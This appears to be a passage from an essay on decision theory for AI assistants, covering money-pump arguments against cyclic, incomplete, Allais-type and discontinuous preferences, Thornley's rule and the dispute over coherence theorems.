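Cyclic preferences give the clearest example of the objection to all these proposals. Suppose an assistant has adopted the flat-hunter's preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) and holds a reservation on X. A dealer offers to exchange X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, charging a fee of 1 each time. If each improvement is worth more than 1 to the assistant, it accepts all three offers. It then has X again but is 3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the offers.

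This works only if the assistant considers one trade at a time. Suppose it knows there will be exactly three offers. It can predict that if it held Y at the third offer, it would pay to go back to X. Trading Z for Y would therefore leave it with X and less money. It prefers Z to X, so it keeps Z. It has paid 1 for a flat it likes better than the one it had.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows that a different series of offers can catch an agent with foresight. The assistant again holds X and knows the whole series in advance:

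1. Pay 1 to keep X and hear no more offers.
2. If it refuses, it can exchange X for Y without a fee.
3. If it refuses again, it can exchange X for Z without a fee, or keep X.

At the last offer, the assistant would take Z. Knowing this, it would take Y at the offer before, because it prefers Y to Z. At the start, it is therefore effectively choosing between X less 1 and Y. It prefers X to Y by more than 1, so it pays. It could keep X for free by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't refuse them all.

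The assistant might try to avoid the money pump by adding an attribute to the outcome, saying that it prefers Y to "X, having paid for what I could have had for free". Gustafsson accepts Maurice's cowardice as an attribute, on much the same grounds as Broome, but he doesn't think it is rational to care about being pumped for its own sake. The assistant knows that it won't end up with X for free, so the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

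The assistant could also resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer it would have to keep X while preferring Z, and he considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference. A designer might not mind that, but if the assistant changes its preferences to stick to the plan, as some defenders of such plans suggest, it has given up the preferences she was trying to protect.

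### The pump for incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences are vulnerable to a different money pump. Let A+ be the Lisbon holiday with free breakfast, A the same holiday without breakfast, and B the Barcelona holiday. The assistant prefers A+ to A but finds B incomparable with both. Its preferences therefore allow it to swap A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves it with a holiday it likes less than the one it started with.

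Its preferences don't force it to do this. If it tossed a coin at each offer, it would end up with A a quarter of the time. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the dealer may simply end up having exchanged Barcelona for Lisbon. A cautious assistant could also refuse the first exchange because it might lead to A. He therefore constructs a pump that relies on this caution. The assistant starts with the Lisbon holiday, this time without any talk of breakfast, and knows that these offers will come in order until it accepts one:

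1. Pay €1 to keep Lisbon and hear no more offers.
2. Pay €2 to keep Lisbon and hear no more offers.
3. Exchange Lisbon for Barcelona.
4. Exchange Lisbon for Barcelona and pay €1, or keep Lisbon.

At offer 4, the assistant might go either way, so at offer 3 it takes Barcelona rather than risk getting Barcelona and paying €1. At offer 2, it is in effect choosing between Lisbon less €2 and Barcelona. These are incomparable, so it might pay the €2. To avoid that risk, it pays €1 at offer 1, even though, as before, it could have kept Lisbon for free.

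In 2023, Thornley proposed that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule defeats both pumps. In the breakfast example, an assistant that has turned down A+ will not take A. In the four-offer pump, an assistant that has refused Barcelona at offer 3 won't take Barcelona less €1 at offer 4, so it keeps Lisbon. It also won't pay €2 after refusing to pay €1. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to Lisbon or Barcelona with no fee, so the assistant has no reason to pay. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

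### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley's proposal was part of a broader argument that "coherence theorems" don't exist. Writers on AI safety had often cited such theorems as showing that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes give up something it values for nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem, also commonly cited, does concern policies that do worse than some alternative in one case and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. Money-pump arguments need further assumptions about how an agent chooses, including that it doesn't follow a rule like Thornley's.

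Critics replied that every theorem has assumptions and that people had already noticed the completeness assumption. One can prove, for instance, that if an agent can put a price on every exchange and can't be money-pumped, its preferences contain no cycles. Being able to price every exchange already implies completeness. Thornley accepted this theorem but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls far short of showing that an agent maximises expected utility. The two sides agreed on nearly all the mathematics and disagreed mostly about whether earlier writers had misled their readers.

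Gustafsson's book predates Thornley's argument but contains a more substantial reply to it. He considers an agent that sticks to its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required sticking to plans in this way. He doesn't think it does, because in his view what an agent should choose depends only on what it can still get. At offer 4, the assistant doesn't prefer Lisbon to Barcelona less €1. Its only reason not to pay is that it could have had Barcelona for free earlier, which is no longer possible.

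This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent would follow Thornley's rule. But a designer doesn't need that claim, because she can build the rule in, and an agent that follows it avoids the loss whether or not philosophers consider it fully rational. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI behaves, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

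Thornley also noted that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. This is true of his arguments for the full versions of transitivity, independence and continuity. But the money pump against strict cycles doesn't need completeness, and neither does one that Gustafsson builds against people with Allais preferences.

### Pumping the Allais choices

Suppose an assistant prefers A to B and D to C in Allais's problem. It holds a ticket that will give it lottery C if a coin lands heads and lottery B if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer to exchange C for D, or B for A, for $2. The assistant will pay for either exchange, so it expects to end up $2 poorer, with a 50% chance of holding D and a 50% chance of holding A.

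Overall, that gives a 5% chance of $5m, a 50% chance of $1m and a 45% chance of nothing, the same odds as the ticket the assistant already holds. If the dealer offers before the toss to go away for $1, the assistant should therefore pay, because otherwise it will end up with the same odds and $2 less. Yet it could have kept its ticket without paying by refusing every offer. The argument assumes only that the assistant would rather lose $1 than $2 when the odds are the same. An agent that follows Buchak's rule has this preference too.

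The verdict changes if the assistant's objective includes a penalty for having refused a sure million. With the utilities used earlier, B is worth 1.04 if nobody offers A, but 0.99 if the assistant turns A down. If the assistant refuses every offer, the ticket is worth an average of (0.99 + 0.11)/2 = 0.55. If the dealer goes away, the ticket is worth (1.04 + 0.11)/2 = 0.575, leaving aside the $1. The payment spares the assistant an offer that would make B worse. An observer who looks only at money sees the same ticket before and after the payment, while the assistant sees two different ones, so they will disagree about whether the dealer has exploited it.

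The designer can't tell from the trades alone whether the assistant spent its user's $1 well. The payment spared the user some pain if the attribute stands for a painful feeling, but it was wasted if the designer added the attribute only to make the choices consistent. She therefore has to test which is true before she lets the assistant trade on the attribute.

### An almost-pump for continuity

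Nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. Gustafsson and Bales both describe the nearest thing, which uses an agent that ranks avoiding some disaster above everything else. If the agent will get a good outcome unless the disaster happens, it will pay a fixed amount, such as a penny, to remove a 1% risk of the disaster, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. The dealer will almost certainly give up nothing in return, but the agent does get a slightly smaller risk for its money.

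Gustafsson finds such behaviour irrational, though he admits that this is less obvious than in the case of a sure loss. Bales sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI to avoid it. A system that considered some outcome infinitely bad would behave this way, and it might not be easy to swindle. If a stranger promises it infinite value in exchange for £100, it still has to consider whether giving him the money is the best use of £100, which it most likely isn't, since he is probably lying.

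### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Developers work hard to make their systems competent, and an agent that keeps paying to end up with what it already had is not very competent. Bales accepts that developers' efforts will therefore move advanced AI closer to expected-utility maximisation, but he doubts that it will become a full expected-utility maximiser.

Satisfying the axioms gives an agent limited protection from exploitation. An adversary can still cheat a consistent agent by lying to it, or take advantage of it by knowing more about the stock market. And to use a money pump against an agent that violates the axioms, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards make decisions by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Presumably the cycles rarely do much harm, or voting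 has advantages that make up for it. A widely used AI assistant may be more exposed than a board, because adversaries could try thousands of offers on their own copies to find one that works.

Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the system describes the world in enough detail, so it would have to approximate. An AI system that helps to train its successor may also have a reason to keep cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the only change it could make is to give its successor a preference for A over C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the first system would consider spending money to make things worse.

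Bales therefore expects advanced AI to come closest to maximising expected utility in the situations it is most likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. The risk benchmark results partly fit this prediction because newer models more often calculate an average payoff, although the two latest Opus models do so less often. The newer models may also have learned to do this from textbook gambling problems rather than from pressure to avoid losses.

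### What each axiom costs to drop

Thornley's rule protects an agent with incomplete preferences only if the agent remembers what it has turned down. If it restarts after exchanging A+ for B and keeps no record, it may then exchange B for A. The same can happen when two copies handle the two offers and don't share their records. The rule also needs an exception for unexpected choices. If an agent turns down $10 in the hope of something better and then unexpectedly has to choose between $8 and $5, either choice breaks the rule, but it should take the $8.

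Following the rule also gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the assistant has given up A+ for B, it will refuse to exchange B for A, as if it preferred B. After many such choices, it may behave as though it had a nearly complete ranking, which depends partly on the order in which people made their offers. This may not matter for holidays, but it matters more if the designer left two options unranked on purpose, for example so that the agent would have no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed.

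Dropping the continuity axiom makes the lower priorities almost irrelevant. Two plans rarely have exactly the same estimated risk of an accident, so an agent that puts safety strictly first will nearly always choose on safety alone, even when the difference is one in a billion and smaller than the error in its estimates. Shakerinava and colleagues mention earlier work that allows each objective some slack. But slack can make preferences cyclic again, for example if the agent ignores differences in risk of up to 0.1 percentage points and then chooses the plan with the higher reward.

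| | Risk of an accident | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 0.00% | 1 |
| Plan Q | 0.08% | 2 |
| Plan R | 0.16% | 3 |

The agent prefers plan Q to plan P and plan R to plan Q, because the differences in risk are small enough to ignore, but it prefers P to R because P is safer by a margin too large to ignore. The students in Tversky's experiment may have made the same kind of cycle by ignoring small differences in the chance of winning. The designer can remove the cycle by measuring slack from the safest plan available. The agent then chooses Q when all three plans are available but R when P is not, so its choice between Q and R depends on which other plans are available.

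Without independence, the agent's choices depend on how it groups its decisions. Suppose an assistant follows Rhoda's rule and can make 100 independent bets for its user, each with an even chance of winning $2.50 or losing $1. If money has a constant value to the user, each bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3.5 = −0.125 on its own, so an assistant that considers them one at a time refuses all 100. Together, though, the bets have an average profit of $75, with little chance of a loss, and are worth about $65 by the same rule. An expected-utility maximiser with the same constant value for money would take the bets either way. To match a user's attitude to risk, the designer therefore has to decide whether it applies to each decision, a day's decisions or a whole year's, and the user has probably never thought about it.
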